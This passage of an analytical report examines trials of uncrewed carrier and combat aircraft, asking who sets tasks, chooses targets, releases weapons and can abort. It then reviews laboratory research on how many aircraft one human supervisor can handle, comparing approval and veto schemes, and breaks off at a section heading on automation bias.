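JPALS relies on satellite signals, which an enemy can jam, and on transmissions from the ship, which an enemy can use to find and attack it. In October 2026 the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division, a Navy test and research organisation, announced that an uncrewed aircraft had landed on a moving vessel at sea without GPS or a pilot's control. Its camera recognised the ship's shape and visual cues, and its software predicted the rise and fall of the deck. The ship needed no special radar or landing equipment.

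How far this applies to a carrier jet depends on the size of the aircraft and the ship. The announcement in Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) gives neither size and mentions only a "tactical drone" and a "pitching vessel". Its photograph shows an aircraft indoors above a scale model of a Yard Patrol craft, a training vessel a little over 100 feet long. The organisation plans to fly larger aircraft next, such as resupply drones, which suggests that the one it flew was small.

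A small drone that can hover may wait for the deck to settle, but a jet approaching at well over 100 knots can't, and it has to place its hook within a few feet. The developers believe the software can scale up to "large, combat-class aircraft", and they are working with the office that manages the Navy's collaborative combat aircraft. If they are right, a jet could return to a carrier that has switched off its transmitters. But under the X-47B's rules, a ship with its transmitters off couldn't have sent permission to land either, and the aircraft would have gone around until it ran low on fuel. The Navy would need another way to send the landing signal officer's consent, perhaps with lights that the camera can read, or it would have to let the aircraft land without that consent.

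### What fifty touchdowns can prove

The X-47Bs touched down on a carrier's deck 50 times, counting both touch-and-goes and arrested landings, and none of the Navy's accounts reports an accident. This is good evidence that automatic landing can work, but 50 touchdowns are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Even if the true risk of an accident were 5.8 percent per touchdown, there would be about a one in 20 chance of completing 50 without an accident (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). For the 11 arrested landings alone, the same calculation allows a risk of about 24 percent per landing.

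The risk was probably lower than that, because the X-47B had also made more than 160 precision approaches and six arrested landings at Patuxent River before its first landing at sea, and engineers had run thousands of simulated landings. They have to rely on simulation because the JPALS target is one large error in 10 million landings. To demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence, the Navy would need about 30 million actual landings without such an error. But the simulation's accuracy depends on its model of the air behind the ship, and in August 2014 the team was still collecting turbulence data to improve that model.

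The Navy also chose when to fly. It sought harder conditions for the November 2013 trials, with winds of 28 to 36 knots from various directions, but a squadron returning from a strike has to land in whatever weather it finds. The 2014 trials included taxiing at night, but the Navy's summaries do not mention any night landings. The crewed traffic that day was an F/A-18 rather than the full deck of a carrier at war, which researchers have so far studied mainly in simulation.

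The X-47B also flew without weapons, and no X-47B or MQ-25 trial has tested landing with weapons aboard or making them safe on deck afterward. An armed aircraft may have to bring its weapons back if it doesn't find its target or get permission to attack. It then lands heavier, and perhaps unbalanced if it has released some of them. The deck crew must make the remaining weapons safe without a pilot to confirm that the switches are off.

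### Why people may keep control of the flight deck

The Navy tried to do without landing signal officers once before, in the 1950s, when it introduced an optical landing aid and thought pilots could use the lights on their own. Commander Matt Pothier, who ran the Navy's school for these officers, told Tucker that the accident rate "increased dramatically" and that the Navy immediately brought the officers back. The episode shows that an aid can improve each approach and still not replace everything the person on deck contributed. It doesn't prove that modern software needs the same supervision, because those aircraft were crewed and their equipment was far simpler.

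One reason to keep the officer is that somebody beside the landing area can see things the aircraft may not, such as a sailor stepping over the safety line, a cable that isn't ready or a hook that hasn't come down fully. This is a better reason than the one Reynolds gave in 2013, that computer code is fast but "doesn't think creatively and it doesn't adapt", because it doesn't depend on how capable the aircraft is. Reynolds's description was fair for the X-47B's software, but the argument is weaker today. A carrier also has only one landing area, so if an uncrewed jet crashes there, the pilots behind it may have nowhere to land, and they will be short of fuel.

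A wave-off also uses only some fuel and a few minutes, and the officer who orders it is close by, with a short data link and a clear view. But refusing to attack a target 1,000 nautical miles away may mean losing it, and the person deciding sees only what the aircraft sends over a link that may be jammed. A navy could therefore consistently require a human veto over every landing while letting software choose targets, or do the reverse.

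The Navy still has a reason to reduce the officer's role, because it wants to avoid adding deck crew and to operate with the ship's radios off. Cameras on the ship could eventually monitor the landing area as closely as an officer does. But before relying on cameras alone, the Navy would have to convince the sailors who work a few metres from the landing aircraft that this is safe, and the X-47B's 11 arrested landings are little evidence.

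## What trials of armed uncrewed aircraft show about who chooses and who fires

The X-47B and the MQ-25 carried no weapons in their trials at sea, so evidence on choosing targets and firing at them must come from other aircraft. The US Navy has flown target drones as stand-in fighters and given F-35 pilots simulated wingmen. The US Air Force has fired a missile from one of its new uncrewed fighters, though not at a real target, and Australia and Turkey have fired at real targets from uncrewed aircraft.

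For each trial, it helps to identify who set the task, who chose the target, who released the weapon and who could have stopped it, because all four can differ within one flight. For example, a fighter pilot might order a drone to guard an area of airspace, software might pick which intruder to chase, an officer on the ground might approve the shot, and a test-range safety officer might be able to end the flight.

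Who chooses the target depends largely on how the order is worded. "Fly to this point" doesn't require anyone to choose a target. When the order is "attack that aircraft", a person has already chosen. Under "keep intruders out of this area", the software must either choose the target or refer the choice to a person.

The evidence is also uneven. The armed services know who held authority in a trial, but they publish only what they want known. The companies know how their software behaved, but they have a commercial reason to describe it favorably. Photographs can show that an aircraft fired a missile, but not who approved the launch.

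### Target drones as stand-in fighters

The Navy has no armed carrier drone to test yet, so it is using the BQM-177A, a small jet that normally imitates an anti-ship missile for crews to practise against. In August 2024 the Navy hired Shield AI, a military software company, to install Hivemind, a program that replaces the pilot.

The first demonstration took place on August 5, 2025, over the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. According to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A target* (2025), Shield AI flew two BQM-177A target drones. One tested software that turns a broad command into continuous movements of the flight controls. The other tested further autonomous behaviours, which NAVAIR doesn't specify. NAVAIR mentions no weapon or target to attack, and part of the aim was to make the target drone manoeuvre more like a real threat.

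The second demonstration, on December 11, resembled combat more closely. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes two real BQM-177As, a virtual F/A-18 and two simulated enemy aircraft. The F/A-18 led the mission and directed the drones to defend particular combat air patrol stations, where fighters circle and wait for intruders. When the simulated enemies tried to enter those areas, the drones responded according to their tasking, which FlightGlobal says was assigned in advance.

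Shield AI (2026) calls the F/A-18 "virtual" and the enemy aircraft "constructive". In the Pentagon's usual terms, a person flies a virtual aircraft in a simulator, while software runs a constructive one. A person was therefore probably leading the mission, although neither the company nor the Navy confirms this.

So the lead aircraft set the task, within a plan people had prepared. The software apparently decided how to deal with each intruder, though with two drones and two intruders there was little to decide. Neither NAVAIR nor Shield AI reports any weapon release, even a simulated one, and Shield AI describes the drones' response as manoeuvring. They also don't report who could have stopped the drones. A Navy official, Veronica Wesson, mentioned a "remote-control operator", so someone was responsible for the aircraft, but it isn't clear what that person could see or override.

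The arrangement would have been much more sensitive if the drones had carried missiles. If they had fired at whatever entered the guarded area, they would have counted as autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The exemptions for supervised defensive weapons might not have applied, because the intruders could have represented crewed fighters. If the drones had instead waited for the lead pilot to choose each intruder to attack, they would have been semi-autonomous.

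Wesson called the December flight the first time "we're flying a fully autonomous aircraft" on a mission beyond its operator's sight. Wesson was describing an aircraft that carried out a mission without someone steering it, which is different from the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Shield AI goes further and advertises Hivemind as able to complete missions "without human intervention", but this is a claim about the product in general, not a result from Point Mugu.

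The Navy called the demonstration successful but published no scores and didn't report whether either intruder got through, how often a person had to step in, or how the drones divided the work. It seems to have achieved a good deal in the 16 months after the contract, including progress on common software interfaces that should let it switch suppliers. If it does switch, the trials of Hivemind will be weak evidence about how the replacement software chooses what to chase.

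### F-35 pilots with tablets

On January 5, 2026, the Navy announced an exercise in its Joint Simulation Environment, a set of cockpit simulators inside domed screens at Patuxent River. NAVAIR reported in *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* that F-35 pilots controlled "multiple" CCAs with touch-screen tablets and engaged "complex threats" with precision-guided missiles. The aircraft, enemies and missiles were all simulated. NAVAIR does not give the number of CCAs.

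The pilots set the tasks and, according to NAVAIR, engaged the targets, but NAVAIR doesn't specify whether the F-35s or the CCAs fired the missiles. FlightGlobal links the tablet commands more closely to the missile shots but doesn't settle which aircraft fired. If the F-35s fired, the CCAs may have been scouts or decoys, and the exercise was about sharing information. If the CCAs fired, a pilot was releasing weapons from an aircraft some distance away while flying another one. The Navy most needs to understand this second case before it arms its own CCA.

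NAVAIR also doesn't report who first identified the targets. A pilot may have found them on the F-35's own radar, or software may have displayed them on the tablet already labeled. In the second case, the pilot's approval would have depended heavily on the label.

NAVAIR estimates that pilots can fly more sorties in the simulator in a week than on outdoor ranges in a year, and FlightGlobal notes that they can use classified sensors there without a foreign military recording the signals. Testers can also safely simulate an airliner next to the target or the loss of the data link at the worst moment. NAVAIR doesn't report whether the exercise included either scenario.

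The Navy planned to add the Super Hornet, the EA-18G jamming aircraft and the E-2D, a radar plane that flies from carriers, during 2026. The E-2D could complicate the question of who chooses, because its crew may have the best picture of the area and could pick the target while an F-35 pilot gives the order and the CCA fires.

A tablet is a cheap way to add new controls to an old cockpit, but the pilot needs one hand and both eyes to use it. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports doubts among manufacturers about using tablets in single-seat fighters, where the pilot is already busy. The published account of the exercise doesn't establish how many aircraft a pilot can direct this way, and controlled experiments would be needed to find out.

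### A real missile and a digital target

In July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile for hitting aircraft beyond visual range. Anduril makes the YFQ-44A, whose production version is the FQ-44A. This was the first time an American CCA had fired a missile, and it is the trial with the clearest public information about control.

*YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Anduril's account of the firing. The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the company's Lattice software then received a target track, a series of position reports for one object. An operator then ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and it fired.

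The YFQ-44A fired a missile from its wing in flight at a target that existed only as data. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Air Force Times, 2026) cites an Air Force spokesperson as saying the missile was inert, which presumably means it had no warhead. The Air Force can learn a lot from such a shot about how the aircraft handles and whether commands reach the weapon correctly, but it can't learn whether the missile would have hit, because there was nothing in the sky for the missile's radar to find.

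The operator chose the target only in a narrow sense, because the people who designed the test had in effect already identified it. The operator received a ready-made track, and neither Anduril nor the Air Force mentions other objects that the operator had to rule out. The shot therefore provides almost no evidence about point 6 in the table of decision points, where a pilot checks that an object is what the briefing described.

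Weapon release is better documented. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release one "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, General Dale White said the tests showed that CCAs could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

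These two statements are compatible, but they allow different arrangements. An operator might press a button for each shot, after which the aircraft checks the range, prepares the missile and releases it. Or an operator might authorise a shot at track 12 if it comes within 40 miles during the next five minutes. In both cases a person decides to release the missile, but in the second the software picks the moment, and by then the operator may have learned something that would have changed the decision.

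Neither Anduril nor the Air Force has published how long the YFQ-44A waited between the order and the shot, or whether the operator could have cancelled in between. The Air Force describes the operator as maintaining command and control "at all times", which suggests that cancelling was possible. The operator's location is also unclear. Anduril called the shot "beyond-line-of-sight", which could refer to the distance from the operator to the aircraft or from the aircraft to the target.

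In the test, the YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles without firing them. Engineers then checked in simulation that the aircraft did exactly what the operator commanded. This was a sensible way to check whether the aircraft would disobey its operator, but finding out whether an operator would give the wrong order requires a different kind of test.

General Atomics planned a similar shot from its YFQ-42A in the fall of 2026. The Navy has reason to watch both programmes because the two companies are also among the four with contracts for concept designs for its carrier CCA. But the promise about human operators is Air Force programme policy and doesn't bind the Navy.

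### Giving orders from another cockpit

In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed YFQ-44A in flight. The Air Force called the pilot an airborne "quarterback" who gave the jet "high-level tactical directives" (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The jet's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside the new drones during the summer but had not controlled them.

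The F-22 pilot clearly set the task. It is less clear who chose any simulated target, because a "high-level tactical directive" could mean "attack that aircraft" or "clear this area", and the Air Force didn't specify which in its description. Nor did it explain how the pilot could have stopped a task, though sending a new directive would be the obvious way.

In July an operator ordered a YFQ-44A to fire a real missile, and in October a fighter pilot directed a YFQ-44A through simulated combat. Neither test involved a fighter pilot ordering a real shot from an uncrewed wingman. The Air Force eventually wants pilots to do this, and a carrier air wing would probably need it.

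Pilots had first practised with an older, larger jet, the MQ-20 Avenger, which General Atomics uses as a test bed. In 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct one. Military Times (2026) covered another exercise with the same two types in February and described the general aim as letting pilots delegate tactical tasks while keeping command authority. Deciding which tasks count as tactical is difficult. Flying to a better firing position plainly does, but working out which of three radar contacts is hostile may be the most important judgment in the mission.

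Shield AI says its Hivemind software flew several Air Force collaborative combat aircraft in formation on October 26 (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) adds that they also practised tactics against other aircraft beyond visual range. This is a company's claim about its own product, though a fairly specific one. Flying in formation can make the chain of decisions harder to follow, because if a pilot gives an order to a group and the software divides up the work, the pilot may not know which aircraft is pursuing which target until the pursuit has started.

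### A jet in California, operators in Maryland

The Navy has also tested its carrier control system on a more combat-oriented aircraft than the MQ-25. On November 5, 2024, Navy operators at Patuxent River in Maryland used it to control an MQ-20 flying from General Atomics' test site in California. The system includes the MD-5 station. At the time, TWZ's *MQ-20 Avenger First Drone Flown Using Navy’s Carrier-Based Control System* reported that the Navy was installing it on all its supercarriers.

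The two places are about 2,000 nautical miles apart, twice the distance at which the Navy wants its future drones to deliver an attack. According to NAVAIR, the operators sent flight commands through a network of satellites in low orbit and received data from the aircraft's mission systems. The data they received is more relevant to weapons than the commands, because an operator who is asked to approve an attack needs to see what the aircraft's sensors detect. The flight showed that some of this information could be sent back, but NAVAIR doesn't specify how much, or whether it included pictures.

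The operators were sending the aircraft flight commands, so they could presumably have redirected it. NAVAIR mentions no target or weapon. The flight is good evidence that the Navy's system can command a jet other than the one it was built for. It also shows that a connection for sending a weapons order over a long distance could exist, but not that anyone has tried to send one.

### Missiles that met a real target

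The MQ-28A Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with Australia's air force, destroyed a real target on December 8, 2025. Defense-Aerospace (2025) identifies the target as a Phoenix, a jet-powered drone. FlightGlobal reports that a crewed Super Hornet passed targeting data to the MQ-28A, which then fired.

This may be the foreign trial closest to what the US Navy is planning, because the Navy flies the Super Hornet from its carriers. A crewed Super Hornet supplied the data, and an uncrewed fighter fired. The Super Hornet's crew may have chosen the target, or they may have passed along a track that somebody else had already approved. FlightGlobal doesn't report who authorised the shot or who could have cancelled it.

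Turkey's Kizilelma, a jet from the drone maker Baykar, fired two Gökdoğan air-to-air missiles in late 2025, shortly before the Australian test. One was fired at a real target drone, according to Trevithick, who doesn't discuss who selected the target or approved the shots. Turkey and Australia therefore tested their missiles more fully than the Americans did seven months later, but the statement accompanying the American test was more explicit about the operator.

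Baykar also makes the Bayraktar TB3, a propeller-driven armed drone that took off from and landed on the Turkish assault ship TCG Anadolu in November 2024. The ship has a bow ramp instead of a catapult, and no arresting cables. The flight showed that a fairly large armed drone can use such a deck. Taking off and landing involve no target, so the flight isn't evidence of how much of an attack Turkey leaves to software.

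The table compares these trials. "Not given" means that the accounts named here don't answer the question, though fuller records may.

| Trial | Real and simulated parts | Who set the task | Who chose the target | Who released the weapon | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-20 under the carrier control system, November 2024 | One real jet | Navy operators in Maryland | No target mentioned | No weapon mentioned | The operators, presumably |
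| BQM-177A, August 2025 | Two real drones | Not given | No target mentioned | No weapon mentioned | Not given |
| Kizilelma, late 2025 | Real jet and missiles; real target for one missile | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| MQ-28A, December 8, 2025 | Real jets, missile and target | Not given | Not given; a Super Hornet supplied the data | Not given | Not given |
| BQM-177A, December 11, 2025 | Two real drones; virtual lead; two simulated intruders | The virtual F/A-18, within a prepared plan | Apparently the software | No release mentioned | Not given |
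| F-35 exercise, announced January 2026 | Real pilots; everything else simulated | The F-35 pilots | Not given | The F-35 pilots, from their own jets or the CCAs | Not given |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | Real jet, inert missile, digital target | An operator | An operator, from a track supplied by software | An operator decided; the aircraft carried out the steps | The operator, according to the Air Force |
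| F-22 with YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Two real jets; simulated combat | The F-22 pilot | Not given | No real weapon mentioned | Not given |

The last column is the emptiest, though not necessarily because anyone is hiding something. Press releases about successful tests describe what happened, and in most successful tests nobody needs to stop anything. But a supervisor who is supposed to prevent a mistaken attack must be able to stop it, so that ability should be tested separately.

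### Plans in Britain, France and China

On November 10, 2026, the head of the Royal Navy, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, announced plans to test Talon Blue, a jet-powered CCA whose first flight Northrop Grumman had announced the month before. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Plans To Fly Talon Blue CCA Drone From British Carrier Confirmed* that Jenkins spoke of a demonstration in British waters in 2027, "including a launch from the carrier". On November 11, Northrop Grumman confirmed that it would work with the Royal Navy on the demonstration over the following 12 months.

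Talon Blue is to fly under Project Vanquish, which Jenkins announced in September 2025. The project originally aimed to launch a drone of this class from a carrier and recover it aboard without a catapult or arresting cables, since British carriers have neither. In the 2026 announcement, Jenkins promised a launch but didn't mention a landing. The jet might take off from the ship and land at an airfield, as the X-47B did after its first catapult launch. Trevithick thinks operating from a carrier may require an entirely new version of the aircraft.

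The Royal Navy has some experience with simpler drones. Since 2023 it has flown several propeller-driven types from its carriers, including General Atomics' Mojave. It has also launched the Nyan, a small jet that destroys itself when it attacks, from a catapult on a trailer. In the remarks Trevithick quotes, neither Jenkins nor Northrop Grumman mentioned weapons for Talon Blue. Jenkins said the trials should provide evidence on how uncrewed combat aircraft can work safely alongside the existing air wing. A first launch would provide evidence mainly about deck operations. For now, Britain's position on weapon release is set out only in its policy.

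France is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 it asked industry for information about an uncrewed combat aircraft that could work with the Rafale M F5, a future version of its carrier fighter, and fly from its next carrier, according to Naval News. France has not yet held a carrier trial of such an aircraft that could be compared with the American ones. Because the ministry's ethics committee wants commanders to assess the situation and set the limits, a useful future trial would record what the commander knew when setting them.

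China may have the most advanced ship-based programme of the three, but the evidence differs in that it relies on outside judgment and inference. Newdick and Rogoway, who are outside observers and don't speak for the Chinese navy, describe the GJ-11 as very mature and adapted for ships. In December 2024, China launched its first Type 076 assault ship, which has an electromagnetic catapult. Helicopters don't need a catapult, so it is reasonable to infer that China intends to fly jets or large drones from the ship.

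Photographs are quite good evidence that China intends to fly aircraft from its ships, because a tailhook or a catapult track adds expense and weight, and nobody installs one without planning to use it. But photographs can't show whether an aircraft needs human approval for each shot, since the airframe would look the same either way. Estimates of how much control China leaves to software should therefore carry much more uncertainty than estimates of what its ships can launch.

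### Jamming, enemies and bystanders

In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on the context and the limits of use than on the system itself. In the trials so far, the testers controlled the context. Testing ought to begin this way, but it leaves out three things that a carrier strike would probably involve.

The Air Force promises that an operator is in control at all times, but jamming can cut the operator's contact with the aircraft. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes Hivemind as software for places where an operator can't keep reliable contact. In those places, the Air Force's promise can be true only if the aircraft doesn't fire while it is out of contact. If it went on to attack a target that a person had already selected, the operator would be in control "at all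 times" only in a loose sense.

Under the Air Force's rule, the aircraft clearly shouldn't fire if the link drops before anyone has selected a target. Losing the link after the missile has launched may not change the outcome. A loss between the order to fire and the launch is also possible, and it is harder to handle because the aircraft has permission to fire and nobody can withdraw it. None of the reports on the trials above describes cutting the link at that point.

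Jam-resistant radios would make the problem less common. TWZ considered it very likely that F-22s would direct CCAs over the data link they already use among themselves, which is hard to intercept or jam. That link suits aircraft flying together, but it wouldn't help an operator at an MD-5 station 1,000 nautical miles away.

At Point Mugu the two simulated intruders tried to enter the guarded areas, which was the situation the drones had orders to handle. A real enemy pilot might instead circle just outside the boundary, or send in a cheap decoy and follow once the drones had left to chase it. FlightGlobal reports the developer's claim that Hivemind can adapt to an adversary and invent new tactics. If so, the software may cope better with surprises, but a supervisor will find it harder to tell whether an unfamiliar tactic is sound or a mistake.

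The most serious omission from these trials is bystanders. A trial can measure how often a system attacks the wrong thing only if it includes things the system should not attack. The YFQ-44A fired at a simulated target in secluded airspace, and the only outsiders that the Navy and Shield AI describe in the December trial were enemies. Software that treated every approaching aircraft as hostile would have done well in the December trial.

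A rough calculation shows how much this could matter at sea. The flotilla of four warships from earlier is somewhere in a circle that also holds about 67 merchant ships. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises 95 percent of warships and mistakes 2 percent of merchant ships for warships. If it searches the whole circle, it will on average label 3.8 warships (0.95 × 4) and about 1.3 merchant ships (0.02 × 67) as targets. About a quarter of the ships on its list would be merchant ships, although the software is right about each ship at least 95 percent of the time. A trial with only the four warships would not reveal this error, because there would be no merchant ships to mislabel.

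A human check would catch some of those errors. The tablet trials could have measured how many by including a few false labels in the display and counting those the pilots rejected.

The Navy can start on the rest before its armed prototypes are ready. It could repeat the December scenario with the same two BQM-177As and add a simulated airliner that strays towards the patrol area. It could also cut the link just after the lead pilot authorises a simulated shot at one of the intruders, then publish what the drones did.

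## What experiments show about people supervising several aircraft

A rule that keeps a person in charge of weapon release works only if that person can attend to the right aircraft at the right moment. Span of control is the number of aircraft one person can supervise without a serious loss of performance. The Navy's F-35 exercise with tablets did not establish that number, so the figures here come from laboratory experiments. Most of these date from 2002 to 2013. Mary Cummings, who did much of the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-wrote many of the papers. The software is now out of date, but the findings about human attention probably still hold.

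### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed an estimate called fan-out, which researchers first applied to ground robots. It is based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore its performance to that level.

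Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If an aircraft can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the supervisor has time for six others (90 ÷ 15) before the first needs attention again, for a total of seven aircraft. Olsen and Goodrich reach the same answer from the share of a person's time that each robot takes up, here 15 seconds in every 105, or one-seventh.

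With seven aircraft, however, the supervisor would be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In this example, the supervisor would be busy 57 percent of the time with four aircraft and 71 percent with five.

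Cummings and Mitchell also argue that the formula leaves out waiting. An aircraft may have to wait because the supervisor is dealing with another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add this waiting time to the interaction time:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each interaction involves 15 seconds of waiting, the calculated number of aircraft drops from seven to four (90 ÷ 30, plus 1). Cummings and Mitchell present this number as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many aircraft a person could control.

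Both versions assume that the aircraft are alike and work independently, that average times are a fair guide, and that the person has no other job. They also treat the times as fixed, which is doubtful. Olsen and Goodrich expected interactions to take longer as the number of robots grew, because the person has to choose which robot to help and then work out what is happening to it. They called this second step context acquisition and thought it was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

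The result also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its goal but is heading into a dead end. It looks effective, so nobody steps in. If the measure were progress along its route, an armed aircraft flying steadily towards the wrong ship would look just as effective.

A fighter pilot directing CCAs also has to fly the fighter. If flying takes half the pilot's attention, a rough adjustment would cut the estimate of four aircraft to two. In a computer model of a pilot working with several drones, the pilot's workload peaked during heavy communication with the drones, and air-to-air combat could delay or degrade that communication.

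### Twelve people with four aircraft each

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, mostly officers or officer cadets. Nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. Each supervised four simulated combat aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft launched with their targets and routes already set. The operator watched their progress, changed plans when something unexpected happened and, with most versions of the display, gave the commands to arm and fire.

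There were four versions, each used by three people:

- a table of times and tasks;
- the same information as a coloured timeline;
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired by itself when the preset conditions were met, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

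Aircraft waited mostly because of problems the operator hadn't noticed, which accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Such waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for aircraft queuing while the operator dealt with another. Typically, an operator forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a threat area.

When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the formula, the estimated number of aircraft one person could supervise fell by 36 percent for the veto display and by as much as 67 percent for the others. People using the display with recommendations performed badly in the busy session. They became absorbed in repeatedly changing the schedule to smooth out predicted busy periods, and lost track of the aircraft. With only three people per display, one or two unusual operators could have produced this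 result, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few.

The veto display's advantage should also be interpreted cautiously because of how fan-out was calculated. When an operator using one of the other displays forgot to fire, the aircraft waited and the researchers counted the delay. With the veto display, the aircraft fired anyway, so an attack that nobody had checked counted as time saved in the fan-out calculation.

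### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

A larger experiment put 42 US Navy personnel at a simulated control station for Tomahawk cruise missiles. Older Tomahawks followed a fixed plan after launch, but the version then in development could be given a new target in flight. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the station's two screens. One showed missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other showed which missiles could still reach which targets, and had a chat window for messages from superiors.

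When an urgent target appeared, the operator had to choose a missile for it. Meanwhile, questions arrived in the chat window, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. The researchers measured workload by how long the operator took to reply. They measured situation awareness, the operator's understanding of what was happening and what would happen next, by how accurate the replies were.

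In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, operators controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) therefore lists the experiment's maximum as 12 missiles.

In 2004, Cummings reported no significant difference in situation awareness between quiet and busy periods. That comparison concerned workload, so it doesn't directly contradict the result for 16 missiles. Cummings also questioned the measure. The questions may have been too crude to detect a change, or the chat window used to measure awareness may have reduced it in some operators.

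The second suspicion had good grounds. Trainers had repeatedly told operators that redirecting missiles was their top priority and chat their lowest, yet many answered every question before dealing with an urgent target. Cummings classed operators as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after the alert. Chatty operators scored lower overall, but the correlation was −0.29, so the habit accounted for only about 8 or 9 percent of the variation in scores. Cummings had not planned this analysis and called it exploratory.

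Still, the finding applies directly to a carrier. Navy ships already relied on chat during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An operator at an MD-5 station would also have superiors asking questions, and a question about how a strike is going could distract the one person in a position to stop it.

Twelve missiles is a high number partly because missiles need little from their operator, since they fly themselves, carry no one and don't come back. An uncrewed jet also flies itself for much of its mission, so one person might plausibly supervise 12 during a quiet transit. That figure is a poor guide to how many jets one person could supervise at the target, where someone may have to compare a sensor picture with a description.

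### Approving and vetoing

In what researchers call management by consent, software proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. In management by exception, the software acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. The first is close to having a person in the loop, and the second to having a person on the loop.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared earlier studies by how much the software did and how many vehicles one person handled acceptably. The table simplifies their results.

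| What one person supervised | What the software did | Largest number |
|---|---|---|
| A small surveillance drone | Kept it in stable flight | 1 |
| The same kind of drone | Also helped with navigation, or sounded alerts | 2 |
| Uncrewed aircraft, in two sets of experiments | Proposed actions for approval | 4 |
| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | Helped with navigation and planning | 5 |
| Munitions that search a wide area | Navigated alone and shared out tasks | 8 |
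| Aircraft under air traffic control | Gave controllers advice | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Navigated alone; the operator decided on new targets | 12 |

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues link the jump from about five vehicles per operator to eight or more with management by exception, in either navigation or the mission. Their classification suggests that navigation mattered more. They rated navigation as fully automatic for both the search munitions and the Tomahawks, but the Tomahawk operators still decided which missile went to which target. A navy may therefore be able to assign more aircraft to one person and still require human approval of targets.

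The comparison can't prove this, because the studies used different vehicles and tasks. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards, and in most of the studies expert observers judged whether performance was acceptable. When a later model of people supervising combat aircraft accounted for missed targets and delays, the best number of aircraft per person was between two and four, and performance fell significantly beyond about five.

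Direct comparisons of approval and veto have had mixed results. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues, published in 2002 and 2004, people controlled up to four aircraft, and approval produced the best performance, the best situation awareness and the most trust. But Cummings and Mitchell had found in earlier work that a veto could improve performance when people scheduled and carried out tasks for several aircraft.

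The difference may come from which decisions remained. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, people had assigned the targets before launch, and the software fired only when an armed aircraft was at the correct target within its time window. Relying on a veto is less risky there than it would be if the software also proposed the targets. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that management by exception can be dangerous in combat, where so much is uncertain, because operators are more likely to trust the software without checking.

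Operators may also approve proposals without checking them. In work Dunlap published in 2006, combat aircraft proposed targets and routes, which the operator could accept, reject or replace. Dunlap tried groups of four, six and eight aircraft and settled on four for the final design. In one experiment, operators had become used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". Even with a person in the loop, the aircraft destroyed more things that weren't targets when the level of automation was higher.

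The choice between approving and vetoing matters more under time pressure. Suppose four aircraft reach their targets together, as planners often want, and the operator needs 60 seconds to check each picture properly. If each attack needs approval, the fourth aircraft waits three minutes before the operator starts on its picture. At 450 knots it would cover 22.5 nautical miles in that time, so it would have to circle, perhaps within range of enemy missiles. If the operator instead has 30 seconds to veto each attack, all four veto periods end before the operator has finished checking the first picture, and all four aircraft fire.

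The fan-out formula uses average times, so it misses this problem. An operator may handle four aircraft comfortably over most of a two-hour mission but have far too many to supervise in the two minutes that matter most. Staggering the arrivals would help the operator, but it would also warn the enemy and let the defences deal with one aircraft at a time.

### Automation bias and trust

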